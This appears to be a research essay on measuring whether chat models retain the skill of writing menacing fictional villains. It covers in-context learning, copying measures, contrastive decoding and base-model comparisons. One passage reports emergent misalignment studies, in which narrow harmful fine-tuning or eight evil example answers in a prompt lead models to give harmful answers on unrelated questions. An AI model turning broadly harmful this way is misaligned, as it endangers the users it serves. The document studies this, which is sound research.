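In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) come closer to the measurement needed for villain prose. They gave base and instruction-trained versions of three models a series of texts from one source, such as one person's opinions, and measured the negative log-likelihood of each text given the earlier ones. In 144 comparisons on free text, the instruction-trained model predicted the texts worse than the base model in 117 and better in two.

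The same models had little trouble using examples on general ability tests. Instruction training raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. The difficulty seems to arise when examples have to override a model's habits, as they do for a villain. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that strong priors may be one cause, but they didn't test this. They also averaged the results over different numbers of examples, so the averages don't show whether the curve shifted or its ceiling dropped. Their prompts were limited to 1,024 tokens, too few for two 400-word villain passages.

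Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side in everyday decisions where, for example, an individualist and a collectivist would act differently. As training continued, the models failed more and more often to choose the other side, even when told to.

The researchers then asked the models which of two answers matched a described view. If a model could identify the collectivist answer but wouldn't choose it, that was a "won't" failure. If it couldn't identify the answer either, that was a "can't" failure. Most were "can't" failures, which looks like lost knowledge. But when Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the worst-affected Llama models to identify matching answers, their ability both to identify and to choose the collectivist answer rose from near zero to over 90 percent on new questions, though they mostly kept their trained preference.

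Knowledge that returns so quickly was probably still in the model. The two kinds of question were worded alike, so some of the recovery may have carried over from one to the other. Even so, the experiment suggests a state between lowered readiness and lost knowledge, in which a prompt can't bring out an ability but a little training can. Dierking and colleagues used instructions rather than examples, so a long series of examples might have brought it out too.

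Some of their models could still argue for the disfavoured side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions. This ability also declined with further training. A model that fails a quiz about Pruett may therefore still be able to write him.

### Measuring villain prose

To apply the law to villains, a tester needs a model that gives the probability of supplied text, and preferably its base version to compare it with. The probability of a whole scene is far too small to serve as p. Comparing a cold scene with a gentle one doesn't work either. If their log-likelihoods differ by 20, as they easily can over 400 words, the odds between them are about 500 million to one, and the curve will be almost entirely at 0 or 1.

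Short, decisive moments would work better. Dr Renshaw puts down her fork and asks what Pruett wants. The tester supplies two replies of similar length and style:

> "Only that you should eat. You have gone quite pale."

> "Only that you should forgive me. I have gone too far."

The tester can use the cold reply's share of the pair's combined probability as p. A single pair could mislead, so the tester needs dozens from different scenes.

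The next step is to measure p with 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 passages in the base and post-trained versions, using several selections and orders of passages for each number. If the post-trained curve rises later but levels off at the same height as the base curve, post-training has probably lowered the model's readiness. If it levels off lower, some knowledge may be missing. If it is still rising at 40 passages, its final height is unknown.

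The tester should repeat the measurements with decent characters, perhaps the pharmacist who wants to help the surgeon stop drinking, because Sorensen and colleagues' results suggest that post-training may make many kinds of free text harder for models to predict. If the ceiling falls as much for the kind pharmacist as for the villains, the problem isn't specific to villains. A drop after many passages could also come from the length of the prompt.

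Two tasks may be too few, because a reply can also fail by making Pruett shout. Arora and colleagues' general law allows any number of tasks, but a full version with cold, gentle and crude villains has twelve parameters. Six prompt lengths and three kinds of example would give only eighteen averages to fit them to. It would be safer to compare the replies in pairs, cold against gentle and cold against crude, and look for a ceiling in each.

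If the cold replies do have a lower ceiling, the tester could check further with a short course of fine-tuning. Following Dierking and colleagues, the tester would train the model only to recognise which of two replies is colder, then measure the curve again on new scenes. If the ceiling recovered after a few updates, that would suggest the knowledge had been hard to reach rather than lost.

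## Recognition, learning or copying: what the examples contribute

If the post-trained model's curve rises as high as the base model's, the post-trained model can favour cold replies when the prompt contains enough passages. But the height of the curve doesn't show how the model used them. It may have used them only to identify which familiar kind of writing was wanted, which researchers call task recognition. It may have learned a new technique from them, which is task learning. Or it may have copied their wording and plot. Only task recognition is clear evidence that the model retained the skill.

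Recognition, learning and copying would each leave different traces in the blackmail scene. If the model only needed to recognise that a quiet villain was wanted, the two passages about Mrs Tarrant and the inspector might help almost as much as twenty would, and Pruett should be frightening in ways that neither passage shows. For example, he might lay a third place at the table and leave it empty all evening without mentioning it.

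If the passages taught the model a technique, Pruett's menace should closely resemble the menace in the passages. He would make kindly remarks that show how much he knows, and the remarks would be better after ten passages than after two. If the villain in the passages waited in silence instead, Pruett would do the same.

Copying is easiest to spot when the borrowed material doesn't fit the new story. For example, a model may copy the detail of ironing a man's shirts and say that Pruett has ironed Dr Renshaw's shirts, even though she is only there for dinner.

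### Examples with the wrong answers

An early experiment suggested that examples mostly help with recognition. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models examples with random answers. For instance, a prompt for sorting film reviews might label a glowing review as negative. They tested six language models, each used in two ways, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples in the prompt.

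Replacing correct labels with random ones generally lowered scores by no more than five points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them more, by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings tested. The models apparently used the examples to identify the kind of text and answer involved, then relied on what they had already learned. Using more than eight examples helped little.

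This applies only partly to fiction. A random label removes what there was to learn from an example and leaves the rest intact. A villain passage can't be separated this way, because the same prose shows both that a cold villain is wanted and how to write one. If a tester shuffled the briefs, so that the one about the opened letter stood above the inspector's scene, both passages would still show the technique.

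*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated recognition from learning more carefully. In some prompts the labels were random, so the model could only recognise the task. In others, arbitrary symbols consistently replaced the real labels. If "0" stands for positive and "1" for negative in one prompt and the reverse in the next, pretraining can't supply the code, so the model has to learn it from the examples.

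Recognition worked even in very small models. With eight random-label examples, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about ten points. Larger models and longer prompts hardly improved on this. When models had to learn new symbols as labels, extra examples helped large models a lot but small ones only a little. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with the new symbols as with ordinary correct labels. Min and colleagues had mostly tested models with up to 13 billion weights, which may be why they saw so little learning.

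Those models are now very old, and they only had to classify texts. Current models are far larger, so a tester should expect them to be able to learn from a prompt.

A villain may keep improving with more passages even if the model is learning nothing new from them. Post-training may have given cold villains a low prior, and a model may then need many examples just to recognise that one is wanted. The finding doesn't rule this out, because the models in those experiments had not been trained to avoid the task.

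Pan and colleagues also admit that what they call "learning" might be an advanced kind of recognition, in which the model matches a new pattern to concepts from pretraining. This is very plausible for fiction, because a model trained on thousands of novels has already been exposed to polite threats. When it seems to learn the device from Mrs Tarrant, it may be drawing on those earlier examples.

### Later work on recognition and learning

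Whether a model learns from examples or is only reminded of what it already knows also depends on how similar the examples are to the new task. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, checked whether models had recognised a task by searching their internal activations for a word that named it, such as "capital". When a model recognised the task, one example worked much better than an instruction alone, and further examples added little. When a model didn't recognise the task, it tended to reuse the answer from the most similar example in the prompt. Larger models did this more because they were better at spotting the similar example.

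This supports the earlier advice to avoid passages about blackmail over dinner, because a model that didn't recognise the task could imitate them closely.

Recognition may also matter less in open-ended writing than in classification. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They found that some heads mainly supported recognition and others mainly supported learning. Switching off the top 3 percent of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were on the list of possible labels from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent. Switching off the learning heads left most answers on the list but made many of them wrong.

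The researchers then had a model write positive or negative film reviews of up to 30 words. They recorded what each kind of head produced when the prompt contained examples, then added that output to the model's activations when the prompt contained no examples. This time the learning heads improved the reviews most. Yang and colleagues reason that a review has no fixed list of answers to recognise, so the model depends more on working out how to get from the request to the text. Fiction has no fixed list of answers either, although a dinner scene is very different from a 30-word review.

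Even when a model performs well, it may not have identified what the examples have in common. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four chat models 100 or 200 examples sorted by an artificial rule. Each example had seven or eight attributes, of which at most three or four mattered. The models sorted new cases correctly 67 to 83 percent of the time. But when asked to state the rule, they never picked out exactly the right attributes, and usually listed almost every attribute. Their stated rules gave correct answers only 50 to 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

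A tester might therefore learn very little by asking a model what makes Mrs Tarrant frightening, because the model could answer poorly and still write a good Pruett. The tendency to include too much may also matter. A model that treats laundry, letters and short sentences as requirements may give its villain all three. Liu and colleagues didn't test concepts as loose as menace, so this is only a guess.

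A model can switch between copying a pattern and doing the task as it is trained. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models subtraction and addition problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continued the pattern would answer 4 instead of 8. They repeated tests of this kind on versions of OLMo3-32B saved during pretraining. Accuracy was 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion, although standard benchmark scores stayed stable. Finished chat models may be steadier, but a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

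### Answers that the examples don't contain

The best evidence of recognition is a correct detail that the prompt could not have supplied. In another of their experiments, Wen and colleagues gave models between 90 and 102 harmless facts about a historical figure without naming him. One figure had a dog called Blondi and liked to travel under the name "Wolf". Once OLMo3-32B had been pretrained on about two trillion tokens, it identified him as Hitler around 90 percent of the time and could often name his doctor too. Neither name was in the prompt, so the knowledge must have been in the weights.

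The follow-up questions were much less reliable, with accuracy varying between 20 and 95 percent from one saved version to the next. A model can therefore recognise who the examples describe and still fail to use everything it knows about him. Similarly, a model that writes a Pruett who does only what Mrs Tarrant does may still know other kinds of villain.

Research on emergent misalignment raises a similar question about malice. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful material, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on other subjects. Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* that narrow examples in a prompt can also make models misaligned more broadly.

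*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports separate figures for examples in the prompt. The researchers showed four chat models eight questions with evil answers, then asked 2,000 ordinary questions from a public chat site. A judge model scored the answers from 0 for harmless to 100 for clearly evil. The average was 17.46, compared with 49.94 for a direct instruction to be evil. The comparison doesn't include the same models with neither the examples nor the instruction, so it doesn't show how much of the 17.46 the examples caused. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with a human's, at about 0.6.

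A shift on unrelated questions is some evidence of recognition, because the model has to supply harmful advice on thousands of subjects that the eight answers don't cover. But the examples could also have taught a very simple rule, to give the worst answer available, and a model that can give good answers needs little extra skill to follow it. Writing a frightening blackmailer is harder, and a high score for evil wouldn't show that the model can do it, since a Pruett who shouted threats would probably get one too.

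The meaning of the broader shift is also in some dispute. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch a model to an evil character, because the harm fades on questions further from the training data. Harm produced by examples in the prompt didn't fade in this way, which might suggest a more general change of character. But they seem to have measured distance from the fine-tuning data, not from the eight examples in the prompt, so the harm may still have faded on questions unlike those eight.

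A villain test can apply the same idea to a harder task. After the dinner scene, the tester could ask for Pruett's household accounts for the month, since the passages contain no accounts. If the model lists the blackmail money as "Dr R., safekeeping, £2,000" between the coal and the window cleaner, it has worked out how a man like Pruett justifies himself and how he would write it down. That would be good evidence that the moral divergence came from what the model already knew, provided that neither the brief nor the passages had described blackmail as a service.

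### The dilemma of many examples

Adding passages makes a cold Pruett more likely, but it also gives the model more to learn from. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a model can learn from a long prompt. The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the sentiment of financial sentences, but rotated the labels so that negative became neutral, neutral became positive and positive became negative. With a few examples, the model did far worse than with normal labels. With hundreds or more, its accuracy approached the normal level. Its confidence fell at first and then rose sharply, which the researchers took as a sign that it was overcoming a bias from pretraining.

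This result comes from one dataset and one model, but it matters because the rotated labels were arbitrary. The model can't have had a suppressed tendency to label good news negative, so it must have learned to do so from the examples.

In a more practical case, translation from English into Bemba, a language spoken in Zambia, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on a standard measure rose from 28.3 with one example in the prompt to 47.2 with 997. Fine-tuning on the same 997 examples gave 47.7, so a long enough prompt helped almost as much as changing the weights. The 997-example prompt contained about 85,000 tokens, roughly four times as many as forty villain passages.

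Large numbers of examples don't always work by teaching, though. Agarwal and colleagues gave Gemini a long list of competition mathematics problems without solutions, followed by four solved ones to show the format. It did as well as it had when every problem came with a solution, or better. They suggest the problems helped the model locate a skill it already had. The equivalent for fiction would be a long list of briefs for cold villains with no passages attached.

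So a model that succeeds with forty passages could have had the skill already but needed many examples before it would use it, or it could have learned the skill from the passages. The invented figures below show how this weakens the test. Suppose the tester calls a test successful if at least half the scenes contain a cold Pruett, and thinks beforehand that the model is as likely to have the skill as not.

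| Passages | Chance of success, skill retained | Chance of success, skill absent | Odds of a retained skill after success | Odds of an absent skill after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 2% | 15 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 70% | 20% | 3.5 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 40 | 95% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

To get the odds after a success, the tester divides one chance of success by the other. This gives 30 ÷ 2 = 15 with two passages and 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, with forty. The odds after a failure come from the chances of failure instead, so with forty passages they are 40 ÷ 5 = 8.

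It therefore helps to start with two passages and add more only if the model fails, since success is most informative with few passages and failure with many. But if the model first succeeds with forty passages, counting cold scenes won't show where the skill came from.

What Pruett does may still help. Forty passages of kindly remarks can teach a model a great deal about such remarks, but they contain nothing about an empty place at the table. Testing therefore reverses the earlier advice about choosing passages. A writer who wants a good scene should show the model several kinds of menace, but a tester who wants to know what the model has kept should show it only one or two and check whether it writes others.

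*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that features that recur across examples become more likely in the output. With the narrow set, forty kindly remarks may therefore lead the model to write only more of them, even if it can write other kinds of menace. A new kind of menace in the output is evidence that the model already knew it, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't.

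### How to measure copying

Some copying is visible at a glance, but a tester with hundreds of scenes needs a measure. The simplest is to count the word sequences that a scene shares with the passages. Mrs Tarrant posted the letter "with a line of her own at the bottom". Suppose Pruett posts one "with a line of his own at the bottom". Each nine-word phrase contains six overlapping four-word sequences. Only two of the six match, "with a line of" and "own at the bottom", because the other four contain "her" or "his", so changing one word hides most of the copying from this measure.

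A measure called ROUGE-L is less likely to miss copying because it finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps. Here that series has eight words out of nine, for a score of 0.89. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) used ROUGE-L to test how often models reproduced copyrighted novels from their training data, and counted a 50-word continuation as copied if it scored above 0.8.

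They also measured whether stories copied a novel's events and characters without copying its wording. A model listed twenty important events from a summary of each novel, and another model checked how many appeared in a newly generated story. A story with more than five counted as copying. They counted characters' names in a similar way. The automatic event checks matched human judgements fairly well.

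Blocking copied wording did not reduce the copying of events and had almost no effect on the copying of characters. When Chen and colleagues stopped Llama3-70B from writing any sequence of words that would match the novels, the share of continuations copied almost word for word fell from 10.5 to 0.6 percent. The share of stories with copied events went from 6.9 to 7.2 percent, and the share with copied characters from 15.6 to 15.5 percent. Telling the model not to copy made little difference to any of these figures. The researchers studied novels the model had memorised, not passages in the prompt, but a tester should still check plot as well as wording.

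A checklist of features would be enough to measure copying in a short villain passage. Mrs Tarrant irons a man's shirts, finds his letter, posts it, adds a line and tells him so kindly. A new passage in which Pruett finds Dr Renshaw's letter, posts it, adds a line and tells her so kindly repeats four of those five features, whatever its wording. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) used a similar score for people who were shown an example before designing, and found that they repeated many of its features even though they said they had tried not to copy it. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes an automatic score for how unusual each part of a story's plot is, which might help find stock plots that a checklist misses.

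Each of these scores needs a baseline, because any two scenes about polite villains will have some things in common. The tester can compare the new scene with every passage in the prompt and keep the highest score, then do the same with passages of similar quality and subject that the model was never shown. If the scene is much closer to its nearest shown passage than to its nearest unseen one, the model probably borrowed from the shown passage. Both sets should contain the same number of passages, since the highest of forty scores will usually be higher than the highest of five by chance.

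Nobody seems to have made this comparison for villains, or measured in much detail how far models copy from example passages in fiction. The nearest study, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), gave six recent models samples of a product reviewer's writing and asked for new reviews in the same style. Gemini 3 Pro matched the reviewers' style best by an automatic measure, but it reused whole sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than human authors repeat themselves from one review to another.

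A tester who looked only at the style score would have judged Gemini 3 Pro the most skilled model. A menace score could be misleading in the same way, because a sentence copied from a frightening passage may still be frightening. Testers should therefore check for copying before comparing models, especially when one model does surprisingly well.

### Why new wording isn't enough

Suppose Pruett says this over the soup:

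> "And your daughter has a place at medical school. She must look up to you so."

In both the remark and the inspector's praise for the map that the boy's father drew, the speaker admires the bond between a parent and a child to show that he could destroy one of them. The model may have taken this tactic from the inspector. A word-matching program would not detect the similarity, because the two passages share almost no words and a surgeon's daughter at medical school is very different from a boy with a pencil.

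Low overlap therefore rules out only copied wording. High similarity in technique doesn't prove that the model learned the technique from the passage, since compliments of this kind are common in fiction. If Pruett occasionally makes such a remark in the scenes written without examples, the model could already use the device, and the passages have only made it more frequent.

A model can pick up a technique from examples without copying any of their wording. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) describes giving a small model, OLMo-7B, either five unusually novel examples or five chosen at random. The novel examples made its own writing more novel on every dataset. The model can't have done this just by copying the examples' wording, because novelty here depends partly on using new sequences of words.

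### What human writers borrow

One could reply that human writers also learn from other people's villains. Few novelists invented the device of the polite threat, and readers don't find a blackmailer less convincing because the novelist has read other thrillers.

The reply is right that examples can influence what people write. In *Inspiration through Observation* (2021), writers saw machine-generated example sentences before rewriting their own. The sentences readers preferred were very slightly closer in meaning to the examples (average similarity 0.925 against 0.922). Examples can also narrow people's ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which product developers who had seen existing products came up with fewer and less original ideas.

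But the reply is about the finished scene, which can be good, and the model's own work, even if the technique came from somewhere else. A writer who only needs a frightening Pruett has no reason to care whether the model recognised the technique or learned it from the examples, as long as it hasn't copied another author's sentences or plot.

The test is meant to show whether the model had the skill before it saw the passages. If a novelist reads three thrillers in a week and then writes her first convincing blackmailer, nobody can tell from the blackmailer alone whether she could have written him the week before. But she will probably remember how she did it and be able to write another next year. The passages don't change the model's weights, so if it learned the technique only from the prompt, the next request without them will again produce a Pruett who weeps over dessert.

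## Getting menace without example passages, as a comparison

If Pruett turns cold only after forty passages, the model may have learned the coldness from them. To avoid this problem, a tester can try to get a colder Pruett without showing the model any villain prose. If that works, the model can't have copied wording or picked up technique from example passages.

A comparison without example passages has to keep them out of fine-tuning as well as the prompt. Fine-tuning a model on an author's complete works, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, only moves the passages from the prompt into the weights. Two better options are to change how the chat model selects words or to use the base model it came from.

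### Amplifying the immoral part of a profile

Before a model writes each token, it computes a score for every token that could come next, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compute these scores twice, once with a persona in the prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The difference between the two sets of scores shows how the persona affects the model's choice of words, and their method exaggerates that difference. This resembles activation steering, but changes the final scores instead of the activations inside the model.

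The decoding method that Jun and colleagues developed, field-aware contrastive decoding, applies the same idea to only the immoral part of a character. It works as follows:

1. Start with the character's full profile, which has separate fields for goals, moral principles, relationships, abilities and so on.
2. Make a second copy and remove every field that a classifier called MoralBERT labels immoral. Personal attributes, such as name and age, always stay.
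3. If fewer than six other fields are left, add some whose morality has little effect on role-play scores, such as extraversion.
4. Compute the scores for the next token with each profile, keeping the scene so far the same.
5. Combine the two sets of scores, choose a token, add it to the scene and repeat from step 4.

The stripped version of James Moriarty, for example, no longer has the goal of running a criminal empire but keeps his exceptional emotional control, so the comparison isolates what his criminal aims add.

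The rule for combining the scores is

z = z_full + α(z_full − z_stripped)

where α sets the strength of the effect. At α = 0 the model writes as usual, and Jun and colleagues used α = 1.

Suppose Pruett's full profile includes his wish to be paid for his silence and his belief that the price is fair, while the stripped profile omits both. The model has just written "Pruett", and the next word could be "smiles" or "snarls". With invented scores and α = 1, the calculation is:

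| Next word | Full profile | Stripped profile | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| smiles | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 + (1.0 − 0.2) = 1.8 |
| snarls | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 + (1.4 − 1.5) = 1.3 |

With the full profile alone, "snarls" is about one and a half times as likely as "smiles". Pruett's motives already raise the score for "smiles" by 0.8 there, but not enough to overtake "snarls". The combined scores count that rise twice, which makes "smiles" about 1.6 times as likely as "snarls".

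The 0.8 comes from the model's own weights. A real model that produced scores like these would already associate Pruett's motives with smiling, even though it usually wrote that he snarled. But if a model associated blackmail with snarling, this method would make it write that he snarled even more often.

### What the method changed

Jun and colleagues tried the method on two models in the CoSER test.

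| CoSER score | Qwen3-8B, usual | Qwen3-8B, contrastive | Mistral-Small, usual | Mistral-Small, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, immoral scenes | 6.39 | 14.38 | 15.78 | 24.38 |
| Fidelity, moral scenes | 11.39 | 13.91 | 27.12 | 26.22 |
| Story quality, immoral scenes | 41.71 | 41.95 | 53.82 | 53.52 |

Mistral-Small's villains improved too, with fidelity in immoral scenes rising by over half. Story quality hardly changed in either model, so the judge wasn't giving everything a higher mark.

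The villains also said very little that a safety filter would flag. Llama Guard, a model that detects unsafe content, flagged 0.69 percent of the immoral characters' lines from Qwen3-8B and 0.50 percent of those from Mistral-Small, roughly double the usual rates of 0.30 and 0.22 percent. This makes sense for a character like Pruett, since a compliment about a surgeon's hands contains nothing for a filter to flag.

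Jun and colleagues also tried simply instructing Qwen3-8B to stay in character, and they tried contrasts that removed other parts of the profile. The table gives the overall CoSER scores.

| Method | Moral | Immoral | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 24.88 | 18.88 | 6.00 |
| Instruction to stay in character | 23.33 | 19.70 | 3.63 |
| Contrast, random fields removed | 24.37 | 19.23 | 5.14 |
| Contrast, all but personal attributes removed | 22.02 | 18.40 | 3.62 |
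| Contrast, immoral fields removed | 27.07 | 22.57 | 4.50 |

The instruction narrowed the gap more than field-aware contrastive decoding did, but mainly by making the moral characters worse. Their score fell by 1.55, while the immoral characters' score rose by 0.82. A tester who looked only at the gap would choose the instruction, even though field-aware contrastive decoding produced better characters of both kinds.

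Removing random fields barely improved the villains, and removing everything except personal attributes made them slightly worse. So the improvement seems to depend on amplifying the immoral fields specifically, which is good evidence that the model was giving those fields too little weight.

### How much this says about menace

The method rules out imitation of passages, but the model still gets a description of the villain. The immoral characters' profiles averaged about 570 words, and Moriarty's mentions that he stays composed in extreme situations and turns his emotions into plans. A profile could easily reveal a technique. If Pruett's included "threatens people by complimenting them", the model wouldn't need to have learned that device already. A profile used to test retained skill should cover what Pruett wants and believes but not how he frightens people.

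The scores are also still low. The method raised Mistral-Small's score to 24.38, slightly below the 25.73 that DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, achieved without it. Human ratings of immoral characters, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 2.69 to 3.25 for a Qwen3 model but only from 3.39 to 3.47 for Mistral-Small. Ratings of the Qwen3 model's moral characters also rose by 0.37, so a large part of its gain wasn't specific to villains.

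Both models are small, with 8 billion and 24 billion weights. The method needs the score of every possible next token and computes everything twice, so people can't use it through an ordinary chat website.

A more faithful villain isn't necessarily more frightening. Yi and colleagues found that models often replace manipulation with shallow aggression, and amplifying a field that describes Pruett as resentful could produce more of that aggression. Jun and colleagues' human raters judged fidelity and dialogue quality, not whether the character scared them.

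Raising α further is risky. When Dong and colleagues told Qwen-2.5-14B to play a student who was bad at maths, it still solved 91 percent of the problems. With their method, this fell to 31.5 percent at α = 1 and 11 percent at α = 2. When the same model played a good student, it scored 92.5 percent without the method, 90 percent at α = 1 and 75.5 percent at α = 2. Setting α to 1 mostly changed the weak student, as intended, but setting it to 2 also made the good student worse at maths. A tester who raises α to make Pruett colder should check whether scenes about the kind pharmacist get worse.

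Another of their results suggests that amplification can partly replace extra material in the prompt. Dong and colleagues gave five models either one or five statements describing a persona and measured how far the models' answers shifted. Amplifying a single statement at α = 2 achieved 44 to 80 percent of the improvement from adding four more statements. These were short descriptions, not passages of fiction, but a model that needs many passages only because it is reluctant might respond to amplification in the same way.

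### Going back to the base model

If assistant training weakened the villains, the base model should write better ones. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) offers a different explanation, that stories with kind, cooperative characters dominate human writing and safety training is a product of that writing. In that case, the base model's villains could be weak too. The available comparisons cover creative writing in general, so they are only indirect evidence about villains.

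In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked a base version of Llama 3.1 and two post-trained versions, all with 70 billion weights, for four-line poems on everyday subjects, without including example poems in the prompts. People then compared pairs of poems, drawn from five per model on each of four subjects, for originality, pleasantness or overall preference.

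The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects but never the most pleasant. Its winning poem about coffee began with adenosine, a brain chemical, while a post-trained model called coffee "a soothing friend". People's preferences matched pleasantness more closely than originality. If people choose similarly in preference training, the training could easily discourage models from writing convincing blackmailers, because such characters are meant to be unpleasant.

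But the base model's poems also had the lowest typical rank for preference, at 10.5 out of 15. It wrote some striking poems and many that people disliked. A base model might likewise write one excellent version of Pruett and a dozen useless ones. Four-line poems also can't show whether it could keep him cold through a whole dinner.

### Anger and fear in continued stories

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used much longer pieces in *Narrative Flattening*. They gave four versions of OLMo 32B the first 40 to 90 percent of a human-written story and had each version continue it. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in every sentence, with "conflict" covering anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The table gives the percentage of sentences with each label, for the human endings and for the model at each stage of training.

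| Stories and emotion | Human | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker*, conflict | 20.0 | 46.6 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| *New Yorker*, fear or nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Writing workshops, conflict | 11.2 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| StoryStar website, conflict | 9.9 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

The final model wrote far less conflict than the human authors in all three collections. The base model was close to the human level for the workshop and website stories, which suggests post-training caused much of the shortfall there. Conflict had already dropped after supervised fine-tuning, so that stage may have contributed to the weak villains that Jun and colleagues found before preference training.

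The *New Yorker* results are a reason not to treat the base model as the ideal. It wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors and about a quarter as much fear, so its Pruett might bang the table throughout the meal. The fear figures are less reliable, however. In a check against labels from GPT-5.5, the classifier missed about half of the fearful sentences and seven in eight of the nervous ones. It also labelled the emotion a sentence expresses rather than the fear a reader feels, so "You have gone quite pale" might count as neutral.

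These continuations still involved some example prose, because the opening of a story can show a model how its characters threaten people. All four versions received the same openings, though, so this doesn't explain the differences between them. The post-trained versions also received an instruction to continue the story. When Li and colleagues added that instruction to the base model's prompt, the emotions in the workshop and website stories changed little. In the *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 79.0 to 68.9 percent, still far above the final model's 20.7 percent.

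### Predictable stories

Post-training also seems to make fiction more predictable. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the beginnings of published and workshop stories. The human writer's next sentence was typically two to four times as surprising to a model as the sentence the model wrote. The gap was larger for instruction-tuned models than for their base versions, but the base models were also more predictable than the human writers. Greater uncertainty was associated with higher writing quality, with diminishing returns at the extremes.

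Post-training may change how a model judges stories less than how it writes them. Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through post-training. Their stories became more predictable at each stage, but when the same models judged pairs of stories, their preference for the more predictable one barely grew. A model might therefore recognise a good, surprising Pruett even after it has stopped writing him. Its judgments would still need checking, because training also made the models more sensitive to the length and order of the stories. When asked which text was more creative, they no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order.

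Some habits in models' stories don't come from human fiction in general. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse". These words were uncommon in published literature and pretraining data but did occur in preference data that all four models had probably used. This is some evidence against attributing every habit to human writing, though a name is much easier to trace than a tendency to forgive characters.

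### What a base model's success would show

If the base model wrote a cold Pruett without any passages, that would show that pretraining had taught it the skill, but not that the chat version still has it, because post-training changed the weights. If passages then produced a cold Pruett in the chat version, they could be bringing out the old skill or teaching a replacement. Getting him from the chat version through contrastive decoding would be more direct evidence that it still has the skill, because this tests the chat version's weights.

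The base model also needs a suitable prompt. It continues documents, so a plain request may lead to a list of similar requests instead of a scene. Writing the first few lines of the dinner would help, but would also supply some of the prose under test. A short introduction from an invented anthology avoids this:

> **The Dinner Guest.** A retired pharmacist invites a surgeon to dinner and asks to be paid for keeping her secret. He is courteous throughout. The complete story follows.

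The tester should give the chat version the same introduction as the base model and collect the same number of scenes from each. Otherwise the base model might do better only because it had more attempts. Extra attempts may help the chat version less, because its scenes are likely to resemble one another. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that overall diversity hardly improved even when each model was given all the stories it had already written.

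If the base model also writes a weeping Pruett, pretraining may never have taught it anything better. But recent base models can already have some assistant habits. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a novel-writing model built from Ministral 3 14B Base. Its developers chose a base model partly because fiction needs deception, which assistant training discourages. After further training only on book writing, the model still solved about half the problems in a maths test written as instructions. The developers suspect that the base model had already seen instruction-like data.

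*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) raises the related concern that recent base models may have trained on text from other language models. A base model could then have learned to write blackmailers who weep from stories that chat models wrote. An older base model would be less likely to have this problem but would be a poorer match for the chat model under test.

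## A worked test and how to read its results

A publisher who wants a chat model to help draft a crime anthology might first test whether the model can still write a convincing villain. Nobody seems to have run the illustrative test below, and all its results are fictional.

### The prompts

The tester asks for the same scenes with five kinds of prompt:

- the brief alone
- the brief with a written description of the techniques wanted
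- the brief with passages about convincing villains
- the brief with equally good passages by the same authors that contain no villain
- the brief with passages of crude aggression

Each kind of passage comes in sets of 1, 5, 20 and 100, and a prompt with only the brief gives the result for 0 passages. That makes 14 different prompts. At 400 words a passage, the longest prompts are about 53,000 tokens.

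The convincing villains in the passages all resemble Mrs Tarrant. Each wants to keep hold of a relative, a lodger or an employee, and uses kindly remarks in a home or an office to do it. The range is deliberately narrow, so any other kind of menace in the new scenes can't have come from the passages.

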